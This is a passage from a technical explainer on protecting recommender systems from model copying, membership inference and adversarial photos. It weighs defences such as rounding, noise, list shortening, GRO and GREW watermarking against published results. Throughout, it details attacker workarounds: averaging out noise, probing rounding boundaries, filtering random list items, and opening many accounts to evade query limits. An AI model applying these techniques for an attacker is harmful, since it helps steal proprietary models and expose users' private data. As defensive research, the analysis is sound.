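Decimal places are a poor way to specify rounding for softmax scores, such as those from Amazon Personalize. In a catalogue of 10,000 films, rounding to two decimal places would turn nearly every score into zero. Rounding to two significant digits would protect much less. The top two scores in Amazon's sample output would become 0.49 and 0.27, and the logarithm of their ratio would change only from 0.61 to 0.60.

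### Tied scores in a sorted list

The second recommender in the earlier comparison gives films Q, R and S scores of 0.31, 0.30 and 0.29, which all round to 0.3 at one decimal place. If the site sorts the films before rounding, Ana still sees them in the order Q, R, S, so an attacker can tell which one scored highest. In that case, rounding doesn't hinder an attacker who trains a copy of the recommender on the order alone.

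The site could round the scores first and then break ties by something unrelated to Ana, such as the item number. It would have to apply the same rule at the cut-off. Otherwise, a top-three list of P, Q and R would still reveal that Q and R both scored higher than S. Unlike plain rounding, this fix changes the list slightly, so people can miss a better recommendation.

### Working around the rounding

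A rounded score still changes when the exact score crosses a boundary. The product at 3.47 needs another 0.08 to show 3.6. Suppose the attacker can change one feature at a time, and the true gradient is again (0.6, −0.2). Raising the first feature by 0.133 would change the displayed score to 3.6, and so would lowering the second by 0.4. The attacker doesn't know that the product was 0.08 below the boundary, but can tell from the two distances that the first feature matters three times as much as the second, which is enough to find the direction of the gradient.

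A binary search takes about seven readings to find each distance to within 1% of the search range, whereas an attacker who sees exact scores needs only one. In practice, every photo edit changes all the features, and customers may notice an edit large enough to reach the boundary.

The attacker can also use random variation, for example by uploading many copies of the photo with faint noise that shifts the score by up to 0.05 in either direction, with all shifts equally likely. If the underlying score is 3.47, about 70% of the copies show 3.5 and 30% show 3.4, so the displayed scores average 3.47. If an edit raises the underlying score to 3.49, only 10% show 3.4 and the average is 3.49. Detecting this change with reasonable confidence (a difference of two standard errors) takes about 30 copies of each version, while detecting the change of 0.002 would take about 4,100 of each.

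Engineers call noise that serves this purpose *dither*. *An overview of low-rank matrix recovery from incomplete observations* (2016) explains how it helps in the most extreme form of rounding, where each observation shows only whether a number is positive or negative. Without noise, nobody could distinguish a table of scores from the same table with every number doubled. With noise, a large positive score gives a plus almost every time, while a small one gives a plus only slightly more often than a minus. Someone with enough observations could therefore recover the table to any desired precision. The error is proportional to

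√(R(M + N) ÷ L),

where R is the table's matrix rank, M and N are the numbers of users and items, and L is the number of observations. Four times as many observations halve the error. The method requires knowing how the noise is distributed. *High Dimensional Statistical Estimation under Uniformly Dithered One-bit Quantization* (2022) also describes dither as indispensable for this kind of recovery.

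A company that adds random noise to its scores and then rounds them may therefore be helping a patient attacker.

### Evidence from classifiers

No published experiment seems to test rounded scores on a recommender, so the best evidence comes from classifiers. In 2016, the machine-learning service BigML returned confidence scores to five decimal places, and Amazon returned 16 significant digits. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) used scores like these to copy softmax classifiers by solving equations. Rounding the scores to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three made the copies less accurate, but still much better than copies made from labels alone.

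Rounding worked better against an attack on decision trees, which sort inputs into groups through a series of tests. The attacker recognised each group by its confidence score, so groups with the same rounded score became hard for the attacker to tell apart. For several trees, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack. Recommenders that score by inner product are more like the softmax classifiers, because the attacker uses their scores as measurements rather than as group labels.

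The same study tested what happens when a service hides its scores. For simple two-class models, an attacker who saw only labels needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with scores. For softmax models with more than two classes, the attacker needed 26,000 queries, 100 times as many as with scores. The copies were still over 99% accurate.

Later work found that rounding did little to protect neural networks. In *ES Attack* (2020), rounding to two decimals had no real effect on any of the copying attacks tested, and the copies' best accuracy rose by 0.55% on average. Rounding to one decimal weakened the paper's own attack but did not stop it.

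Hiding scores had a much larger effect on attacks that alter images. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues made small changes to photos so that a classifier would put them in a chosen wrong category.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of every category | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top category and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
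| Top category only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Without probabilities, the attacker needed more than 230 times as many queries. Ilyas and colleagues got around the missing numbers with a substitute score,

substitute score = k − rank,

which they averaged over 50 copies of the image with slight random noise. On a list of ten, a category in third place scores 7. If half of the noisy copies put it third and the other half put it fourth, the average is 6.5. The noise turns whole-number ranks into a finer measurement, just as it does for rounded scores.

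A seller could use the same formula on a short recommendation list, but only if the product was already on it. Ilyas and colleagues solved this by starting with a photo from the chosen category, such as a dog, and gradually making it look like the original photo. That would be harder in a shop, since Cohen and colleagues found that even giving a product a best-seller's photo almost never got it into the top 20.

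Their results also don't mean that hiding a recommender's scores would make an attacker need 230 times as many queries. Their attacker went from seeing every probability to seeing a single label, whereas Cohen and colleagues' attacker could still see the product's exact rank among hundreds of thousands. A shop that shows only a dozen products reveals something closer to a single label. Label-only attacks have also come to need fewer queries. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) chooses each query with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier answers to predict which query would be most informative.

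Membership inference against classifiers works about as well without scores as with them. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues submitted many slightly altered versions of a record and counted how often the classifier still gave the right label, because classifiers tend to keep labeling training examples correctly under larger changes. On a dataset of purchases, this attack was 87.4% accurate, compared with 86.1% for an attack that used scores. On a dataset of locations, it was 89.2% accurate, compared with 92.6% for the score attack. The label-only attack used 10,000 queries per record in these tests, although about 2,500 were enough to match the score attack on a set of small photos.

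They also tested MemGuard, a defence that distorts the scores without changing the predicted label. It reduced the score attack to 50%, no better than guessing, but had no effect on the label-only attack. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call defences of this kind "confidence masking" and expect rounding to fail for the same reason.

These accuracies probably overstate the danger to any one person. The classifiers had small training sets and memorised much of them. On one set of photos, an attack that simply guessed that every correctly classified photo was in the training data was 83.5% accurate. *OSLO* (2024) notes that label-only attacks typically need many queries and struggle to identify many members without also flagging non-members.

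Something similar might work on a sequential recommender, which learns to predict the next item from a history much as a classifier learns to predict a label from a photo. To find out whether the training data include Ana's viewing of a certain film, the attacker could submit many altered versions of her earlier history and count how often the film appears in the top ten. The submitted histories would not contain the film, so the site should not filter it out. None of the recommender attacks described so far uses this method. The attacker would need to compare the count with counts for people of similar tastes, because a popular film might appear for almost any history.

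### Adding noise to scores

Noise can obscure a score without creating fixed boundaries, but an attacker can average the noise away if the site draws new noise for every response. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, about 200 readings of each photo are enough to detect a change of 0.020.

The site could instead return the same noise whenever someone repeats a query. Carlini and colleagues tested such noise on logits and found that adding more made the stolen layer less accurate and the model less useful. For a recommender that uses photos, though, the site has to decide what counts as the same query. If the noise depends on the exact photo, the attacker can get new noise by changing a few pixels. If it depends only on the user and the product, it is the same for every version of the photo and cancels when the attacker subtracts one version's score from another's. This noise would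 still interfere with recovering the item vectors.

Noise can also disguise how many dimensions a model has. Carlini and colleagues added extra dimensions filled with random values to GPT-2 Small, so that it seemed to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768. The same method could presumably work for a matrix factorisation model.

*Differential privacy*, a formal guarantee that noise can provide, limits how much adding or removing one record can change the probability of any output, usually to a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy. As He and colleagues explain, this also limits membership inference. If ε is 1, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly flag at most about 2.7% of members.

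A common way to do this is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution whose scale is the largest effect one record can have on the score, divided by ε. If one purchase can change a score by at most 0.1 and ε is 1, the scale is 0.1, which is five times the gap between Ana's top two films. But ε has to cover everything the company releases. Under the simplest accounting, 100 scores would get an ε of 0.01 each, and the scale would rise to 10, which would make scores between 0 and 1 meaningless. The company would also have to prove that no purchase could change a score by more than 0.1, which is difficult for a trained model. And if the site still sorts the list by the exact scores, the guarantee does not cover the list.

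He et al. found that differential privacy weakened attacks on recommenders but made recommendations much worse. In a system that trains on users' own devices, it reduced the effectiveness of an attack by up to 67% but lowered recommendation accuracy by 65%. In a centralised system, it reduced attack effectiveness by 40% and recommendation performance by 90%. The first test added noise during training, so it doesn't show what adding noise to displayed scores would do. A method that trains the recommender to make members and non-members look alike did better, reducing attack effectiveness by up to 37.8% and recommendation performance by up to 12.7%.

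Even perfect privacy for the training data would not prevent someone from copying the model. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* gives the example of a learning algorithm that sets every weight to zero, whatever the training data. The resulting model reveals nothing about the people in that data, but anyone can still copy it.

### What users and businesses lose

Most shoppers don't see a site's scores now, so they wouldn't notice if the site hid them. MovieLens members do see predicted ratings, and hiding them would remove a useful warning. Every ranked list has a top item, even when nothing on the list suits the member. A predicted rating of two stars for the top item lets the member see this. Ratings rounded to the nearest half-star would be nearly as useful for this as exact ones.

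Hiding scores would affect businesses that rent a recommender more, because they may use scores to filter recommendations or trigger notifications. The service could apply these rules itself and return only the result, but the businesses would have less freedom to change them. Each rule would also give an attacker a new threshold to test. If a shop notifies Ana only about products that score above 0.2, an attacker with a copy of her account can learn from each notification that the product's score is above 0.2.

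In most cases the shop can keep the exact scores on its own server and remove them from what it sends to the browser. This protects against outsiders while leaving the scores available to staff. Where customers do need to see scores, rounding is more effective with a limit on queries, because the attacker needs many more readings when scores are rounded. But Carlini et al. and Choquette-Choo et al. both warn that attackers can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts.

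### Does the law require scores?

European law does not generally require a site to display its scores. Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and why some matter more than others. A platform can say it relies mostly on viewing history without telling Ana that film P scored 0.76. Article 40 gives regulators and approved researchers access to data from the largest platforms, which could include scores, but it does not make those scores public.

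Ana may have a right to her own scores under data-protection law. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and a stored prediction of what Ana will like probably qualifies. In their 2017 guidelines on data portability, the EU's data-protection authorities treat the results of a recommendation process as inferred data, which people can ask to see but have no right to move to another service. The regulation's preamble says the right of access should not adversely affect trade secrets, which gives companies some room to object. A company that calculates scores when needed and then discards them may have nothing to hand over.

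Such requests would be useless for probing photos. A company normally has a month to answer each one, so 640 readings in sequence would take about 53 years, and the company can refuse excessive requests. The same kind of request could be more useful for recovering item vectors. If a company stored a score for every item and had to release those scores, 200 volunteers with different tastes could supply enough rows of the table to reconstruct a model with 200 dimensions.

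The EU's 2019 regulation on platforms and their business users requires marketplaces to tell sellers which main parameters determine their ranking. As adopted, it does not require them to disclose algorithms or any information that would, with reasonable certainty, make it possible to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results.

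## Shortening, shuffling and altering the list

A site that hides its scores still shows a list, and most of the attacks described so far can work from a list alone. The operator can shorten the list, swap some of its items, scramble its order, or train the model to produce lists that mislead anyone trying to copy it. Unlike hiding scores, these measures usually change what people are recommended, so their drawbacks for users matter more.

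### Shortening the list

Zhao, Jing and colleagues ran their copying attack against a NARM recommender for Amazon beauty products, with lists of 10 to 200 items. As the lists got longer, the copy became more accurate and agreed with the target more often. They suggest limiting list length as a practical defence, because people rarely browse far down a list.

A shorter list mainly forces the attacker to send more queries. By the earlier bit count, an ordered list of 100 items from that catalogue of 54,542 products carries up to 1,573 bits, and a list of ten carries up to 157. Ten short lists for ten different histories can therefore carry about as much as one long list. But products that never reach anyone's top ten stay hidden, no matter how many short lists the attacker collects.

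An attacker may also find ways to see further down the ranking. If a shop lets people browse by category, an attacker can see up to 200 items by viewing the top ten in each of 20 categories. A "not interested" button may remove one item from Ana's list and reveal the next. If it changes nothing else, she can work through the whole ranking by pressing it repeatedly.

Cutting a list from 200 items to 100 barely affects users if nobody scrolls past 50. Shortening the list does more harm on a site that shows only ten items. In the tests for *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems*, an unprotected SASRec model put the next film a person watched in its top ten 27.2% of the time and in its top five 19.2% of the time. Cutting the list from ten items to five would therefore lose 29% of the hits. The loss would be 17% on Steam games and 49% on beauty products.

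Shortening the list affects a wider range of attacks than any other change to it. It made photo attacks much weaker on clothing, and it keeps a fake-profile attacker's hit count at zero for longer. He et al. note that a short list may also hide patterns that distinguish members from non-members. But the membership attack that compares a person's list with an empty account's worked slightly better with ten films than with 100, at least against one recommender.

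### Replacing items at random

Zhao, Jing and colleagues also tested a simple defence that replaces 10% of each list with random items from the catalogue, so a list of 100 contains ten items unrelated to the customer. A copier's training method treats these items as genuine recommendations and teaches the copy to score them above most of the catalogue.

The test used the same NARM recommender and beauty products:

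| Source of the queries | Agr@10, original lists | Agr@10, altered lists | Agr@1, original lists | Agr@1, altered lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | 0.626 | 0.356 | 0.439 | 0.262 |
| Grown sequences, random choice | 0.321 | 0.323 | 0.273 | 0.266 |
| Language model plus random sequences | 0.639 | 0.448 | 0.496 | 0.429 |

The best attack lost about 30% of its agreement and the random one lost 43%. The measurement alone can't explain losses this large. Even if the researchers compared the copies with the altered lists, where about one item in ten is unpredictable, an agreement of 0.639 would drop only to about 0.58.

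The results of the older attack, which uses grown sequences, hardly changed. Its copy of the target was already poor, so it had less room to get worse. The random replacements may also have helped by adding other products to its histories, which normally contain only those the target tends to recommend.

Zhao, Jing and colleagues call the effect on recommendations slight but give no figures. If the replacements fall evenly over the list, they remove roughly 10% of the hits, and a product picked at random from 54,542 is almost never a hit itself. On a page with a dozen products, a customer would see about one that made no sense. That seems a noticeable loss of quality, though a site could confine the replacements to the lower part of a long list.

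The attacker in this test did nothing to remove the noise. If the site draws new replacements for every response, the attacker can submit each history three times and keep the items that appear at least twice. A genuine item has a 97% chance of being kept, while a replacement almost never appears twice. A budget of 5,000 sequences would then yield clean lists for about 1,670 histories.

The site could prevent this by always making the same replacements for the same history. The attacker might then change one old item in the history, which would often keep most of the genuine recommendations but bring in new intruders. A language model that reads product titles might also spot some of the intruders without any extra queries.

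### Scrambling the order

Shuffling keeps every recommended item and removes only the order. Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested shuffling and reversing the list as simple alternatives to their own defence. Their target was a BERT4Rec recommender that returned 100 items, and the attacker used Yue and colleagues' method with 3,000 grown sequences.

On Steam, neither change stopped the copying. The copies recommended about as well as the target did with its scrambled lists, and sometimes better. Scrambling makes the target's recommendations worse, so a copy could outperform the target without closely matching the original model. Zhang, Yin and colleagues measured only how well the copies predicted people's choices, not how often they agreed with the target. Still, the copies evidently learned to make useful recommendations from lists whose order was random or wrong.

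The copier's loss function helps to explain this. Scrambling spoils the part that compares neighbours on the list but leaves intact the part that compares listed items with unlisted ones. If Ana's list arrives as R, P, Q, the copy still learns that all three films should score higher than S and T.

An ordered list of 100 games from Steam's 13,046 carries up to 1,367 bits, of which only 525 come from the order and 842 from which games are on the list. An attacker can also recover some of the order by comparing many unordered lists. For example, if the attacker submits slightly different versions of Ana's history, and P stays in the top three every time while R sometimes drops out, then P probably scores higher than R.

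Shuffling also fails if the caller can choose the length of the list, as Amazon Personalize allows. An attacker could request the top ten and then the top eleven for the same history. The item that appears only in the second list is ranked eleventh, even if both lists are shuffled.

Reversing the list is even weaker against an informed attacker, who can reverse it again. Against the standard attacker on MovieLens-1M, reversing protected the model about as well as Zhang, Yin and colleagues' own method when the attacker had 1,000 query sequences, but it failed at 5,000.

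Shuffling would help a little more against attacks that use position. The copying method of Zhang, Li and colleagues gives more weight to items near the top of the list. After a random shuffle, every item would get the same weight on average, so the method would lose whatever it gains from the weighting. The membership attack of Zhang, Ren and colleagues would also lose the benefit of weighting recommendations by position, but it works with equal weights too. Shuffling wouldn't affect an attacker who tunes fake profiles by counting hits.

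Users would notice the shuffling. Suppose the item a person wants is first on a list of ten, which gives an NDCG of 1. If the site shuffles the list, the average NDCG falls to 0.45. It falls further if the site shuffles 100 items and shows only the first ten, because that item then has a 90% chance of being left off the page.

### Training the target to mislead a copier

Zhang, Yin and colleagues' own method, Gradient-based Ranking Optimization (GRO), trains the recommender to produce lists that are still useful to people but hard for a copy to learn from. During training, a *student model* stands in for the attacker's copy, and the recommender learns both to make good recommendations and to increase the student's loss.

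The difficulty is that training needs gradients, and a ranked list has none. A film is either in first place or it isn't. GRO gets around this by writing the list as a *swap matrix*, with a row for each place and a column for each item. For the list P, Q, R, the matrix is:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second place | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third place | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose these are the only three films, so the student's loss only compares neighbours. The student scores P at 2.0, Q at 1.8 and R at 1.5, and the margin is 0.5. Its loss is

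max(0, 1.8 − 2.0 + 0.5) + max(0, 1.5 − 1.8 + 0.5) = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

Raising the score in first place by a small amount lowers this loss by the same amount, and raising the score in third place increases it by the same amount. In second place, the two effects cancel. The gradient for each cell is therefore −1, 0 or 1, depending on the row, multiplied by the student's score for the film:

| | P | Q | R |
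|---|---|---|---|
| First place | −2.0 | −1.8 | −1.5 |
| Second place | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third place | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

GRO picks the largest number in each row. This puts R first and P third, and Q can stay second because its row is tied. On the new list, R, Q, P, the student's loss is 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5, three times the previous loss.

The target shouldn't simply adopt this list, because it would be bad for Ana. With a large catalogue, the list may not even be possible. In every row where the multiplier is negative, the largest gradient belongs to the item that the student scores lowest, so the same item can win several places at once. GRO therefore only pushes the target's scores towards the new list, using the *swap loss*

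L_swap = (1/k) · Σ max(0, t(a_i) − t(b_i) + m),

where t is the target's score, a_i is the item now in place i, b_i is the item that GRO would prefer there, and m is a margin. With Ana's original scores of 0.76, 0.74 and 0.50 and a margin of zero, only the first place contributes, and the loss is 0.26 ÷ 3 = 0.087. Training can reduce it by raising R or lowering P. The target's ordinary loss resists this, because it rewards accurate recommendations, and a weight λ sets the balance between the two. When training ends, the operator discards the student and deploys the target.

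On both MovieLens datasets, GRO kept the target more accurate than shuffling or reversing did, and the copies were the least accurate. On Steam, GRO reduced the target's accuracy slightly more than scrambling did, but it also greatly reduced the accuracy of the copies, which scrambling had not done. GRO also worked when the attacker used a NARM model to copy the BERT4Rec target, and with 1,000 or 5,000 sequences instead of 3,000.

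An operator would have to tune the defence carefully. The best λ was 0.1 on MovieLens-1M, 1.0 on MovieLens-20M and 0.001 on Steam, although the paper's discussion gives different best values for the last two. The extra gradients also make training slower. With 100 places and 13,046 games, each swap matrix has 1.3 million cells. Zhang, Yin and colleagues save time by training the model normally first and adding GRO at the end.

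GRO's protection depends heavily on how the attacker trains the copy. The protected target's misleading lists are still good enough for customers, so a copy that reproduced them perfectly would be just as good as the target. GRO therefore has to rely on making the lists hard to learn from. Its student uses the same loss function as the attacker in the tests, so an attacker who ignored the order of the list, or who used the loss based on a series of draws, might do better.

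### Changing only the close calls

A system can lose less recommendation quality by altering a recommendation only when the alternative is nearly as good. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu, 2026) studies systems that predict the value of several options and then choose the best combination within some limit, such as up to three of five types of video to show a user. The attacker sees the choice but not the predictions, much as with an unordered list.

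Elmachtoub and colleagues explain how a limit on the number of items helps an attacker. If a system decides separately whether to show each item, its choices reveal only whether each predicted value is positive or negative. With a shared limit, showing one item can mean leaving out another, so the choices reveal how their predicted values compare. They prove that if the model is linear and the attacker can submit any input, the choices made under a shared limit can determine the whole model, up to a positive scaling factor. They also show that an attacker learns most from inputs where two choices are nearly tied.

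The defence targets those inputs. When Ana's top films are P at 0.76 and Q at 0.74, a system that recommends a single film could show either one and lose at most 0.02, but it would not show R at 0.50. The defence checks whether the predicted values lie within a small angle ε of the region where a neighbouring choice would be best. If so, it picks at random from the eligible choices. It then stores the result and reuses it whenever the same set of choices comes up, so repeating a query doesn't give the attacker a fresh sample.

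In a simulation with five options and ten input features, three attacks recovered the undefended model almost perfectly with 3,000 queries. With ε set to 0.0015 radians, less than a tenth of a degree, the attacks' errors were larger at 3,000 queries but still falling. The defence also hindered the attacker more than adding random noise to every prediction did, for the same loss in the quality of the choices.

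The researchers ran a second test on data from 1,000 users of a short-video app. As they allowed worse recommendations, the attackers' errors grew, especially for the attack that looked for close calls. The test was small compared with ranking thousands of products, and the method would need changes to handle a long list. But swapping neighbours with nearly equal scores should still harm recommendations much less than shuffling the whole list.

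### Randomising what newcomers see

Zhang, Ren and colleagues defend against membership inference with *popularity randomisation*, which gives non-members a random selection of popular items. In their tests, the site chose each non-member's 100 items from the 1,000 most popular instead of showing all non-members the same top 100.

The defence reduced the attack's AUC by more than 12% against item-based filtering, 33% against the latent factor model and 41% against neural collaborative filtering (NCF). On Amazon's music data, the AUC for NCF fell from 0.987 to 0.576, close to guessing. In plots of the users' feature vectors, members and non-members overlapped a good deal under the latent factor model but very little under item-based filtering, which may explain why the defence worked better on the latent factor model.

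For item-based filtering on MovieLens, the defence reduced recommendation performance by 2%. This reduction affects newcomers, who have no personal list and may judge the site by the first items they see. If the 2% is an average that includes members, the reduction for newcomers was larger. MovieLens-1M contains only 3,706 films, so the "most popular" 1,000 make up over a quarter of them.

*Debiasing Learning for Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems* retested popularity randomisation against its own, stronger attack. The defence weakened both the old and the new attack in every setting, but the new attack still had the higher AUC.

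It would probably be less effective against the attack that uses an empty account. That attack compares averages, and the average of 100 randomly chosen items varies only about a tenth as much as a single item does. A non-member's list would therefore stay close to the popular average, and the attacker could open several empty accounts to estimate that average more precisely. Chi and colleagues suggest, but don't test, a similar defence that mixes random items into non-members' lists. The attacker infers that someone is a member when their list resembles their history, and random items wouldn't create that resemblance for a non-member.

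A site could remove the difference between personal and popular lists by personalising recommendations for everyone, as sequential recommenders can do. This would also improve recommendations for newcomers. An attacker could still look for subtler effects of training, but the two simplest attacks would lose the signal they rely on.

### Marking a model to prove copying

Watermarking may help the owner of a recommender prove that someone copied it, though it doesn't prevent the copying. Earlier methods trained the model to memorise sequences of items that no real customer would choose. *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* found that these marks often disappear when someone copies the model, leaving no trace in five of nine tests. The paper proposes an alternative called GREW, which adapts a method for marking text written by language models.

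GREW uses a secret key to divide the catalogue into "green" and "red" items and adds a small bonus to the green items' scores. If Q is green and P is red, a bonus of 0.03 raises Q's score from 0.74 to 0.77, just above P's. One such swap doesn't prove copying, but if a competitor's recommender favours green items over thousands of lists, the owner can argue that it learned to do so from the original.

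To colour the items, GREW multiplies each item's vector by a secret direction, which gives a single number c. It calculates a shift s from the key and the customer's history, and makes the item green if

|sin(ω(c + s))| ≤ threshold.

Similar items have similar values of c, so they usually have the same colour, and the bonus favours a whole style of product instead of scattered items. The division into colours changes with each history, which makes the pattern harder to discover. Only items already near the top of the ranking can receive the bonus, and it shrinks when the model scores one item clearly above the rest.

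The owner later submits many histories to the suspected copy, works out which items should be green for each one, and calculates

Z = (p − γ) ÷ √(γ(1 − γ) ÷ N),

where p is the observed share of green items, γ is the share expected by chance and N is the number of recommendations. The researchers claim ownership if Z exceeds 4, which should happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests.

On MovieLens, the share of green items in the top 20 rose from 33.9% to 58.7% for SASRec, from 29.9% to 45.0% for BERT4Rec and from 32.2% to 54.9% for NARM. Accuracy, measured by Recall@10, fell by 4.6% for NARM on MovieLens and by about 1% or less in the other cases where it fell. It rose by more than 10% for two models on beauty products, probably because of chance differences between training runs.

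The evidence from copied models is much weaker. The copies had Z-scores of 5.1 for BERT4Rec and 6.5 for SASRec, both above the threshold. But an unmarked SASRec model would also exceed it. Its green share was 33.9%, compared with an expected 33%, and over 120,800 recommendations this gives a Z-score of about 6.9. The formula treats each recommendation as an independent draw, but popular items appear on many lists and similar items share a colour.

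If the researchers tested the copies on the same number of recommendations, the copies' Z-scores correspond to less than one percentage point of extra green items. The three unmarked models differed from one another by up to four points, so an owner who relied on this test could accuse an innocent competitor. A fairer test would count green items under thousands of randomly chosen keys and check whether the real key produced an unusually high count.

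The researchers also report their confidence that a copy carries the mark, which they define as one minus the p-value. When BERT4Rec copied a NARM model, the confidence based on the first item of each list was 95.9%, which corresponds to a Z-score of only 1.7, far below their threshold. The result passed the threshold with the top 20 items, so an owner needs fairly long lists from the suspect.

GREW also made copying slightly harder. Agreement@10 fell from 0.498 to 0.419 for BERT4Rec and from 0.424 to 0.326 for SASRec. Agreement on the first item hardly changed for BERT4Rec and rose a little for SASRec. A copy can't easily learn a preference that changes with every history, which would explain both the lower agreement and why so little of the mark survives in the copies.

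### Limiting and detecting queries

A site can also limit how many lists each visitor gets. Such a limit is more likely to stop an attacker than the cost of copying, which is very low. Zhao, Jing and colleagues' attack on beauty products uses 5,000 histories of 50 items, which takes about 50,000 requests at five items per request. With a limit of 100 requests a day per account, the attack would take 500 days with one account, or ten days with 50 accounts.

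Strict query limits inconvenience real customers, because every page with recommendations may count as a query. Loose limits may achieve little. Yue and colleagues found that extra queries eventually stop helping, so an attacker can make fewer of them without getting a much worse copy of the model.

Detecting suspicious histories is another option, but Zhang, Yin and colleagues doubt that it works well for recommenders. Real people behave irregularly, so it is hard to define an abnormal sequence, and an attacker can change the pattern of queries after being caught. Language models may make detection harder. In Zhao, Jing and colleagues' tests, the complete attack's histories matched the item frequencies in real data 65% more closely than the older attack's, but matched the transitions from one item to the next only 5% more closely.

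Those histories include many random sequences. For beauty products, the researchers' formula gives about 2,500, half the total budget. A customer who buys 50 unrelated products in a row should be easier to spot than one who follows recommendations. Blocking only the random sequences could weaken the attack considerably, since they contributed much of its success.

### Attackers who know about the defence

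Most of these tests used an attacker who didn't react to the defence. Zhao, Jing and colleagues ran the same copying attacks with and without random replacements. GRO and GREW were both tested against Yue and colleagues' standard method. The GREW evaluation also included a simple detector, which couldn't spot the watermark, but it didn't include an attacker who was trying to remove it. Because the green items change with the history, such an attacker could partly cancel the bonuses by submitting several slightly different histories and combining the lists.

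The test of popularity randomisation was closer to fair. Zhang, Ren and colleagues' plots show the defence applied to both the target and the attacker's shadow recommender, so the attack appears to have trained on randomised lists. The attack still failed against the latent factor model. This is better evidence for the defence than a test against an unprepared attacker, although it covers only one way an attacker could use the lists.

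Elmachtoub and colleagues tested their defence against several ways of choosing queries. An attack that mixed close calls with random inputs usually did at least as well as the others, which suggests that attackers can adapt by relying less on the altered answers. The researchers leave attackers who explicitly model the defence to future work. Such an attacker might notice that the stored answers always settle a close call between P and Q in the same direction. This shifts the boundary between P and Q by a small angle instead of blurring it, and an attacker who knew ε might be able to correct for the shift.
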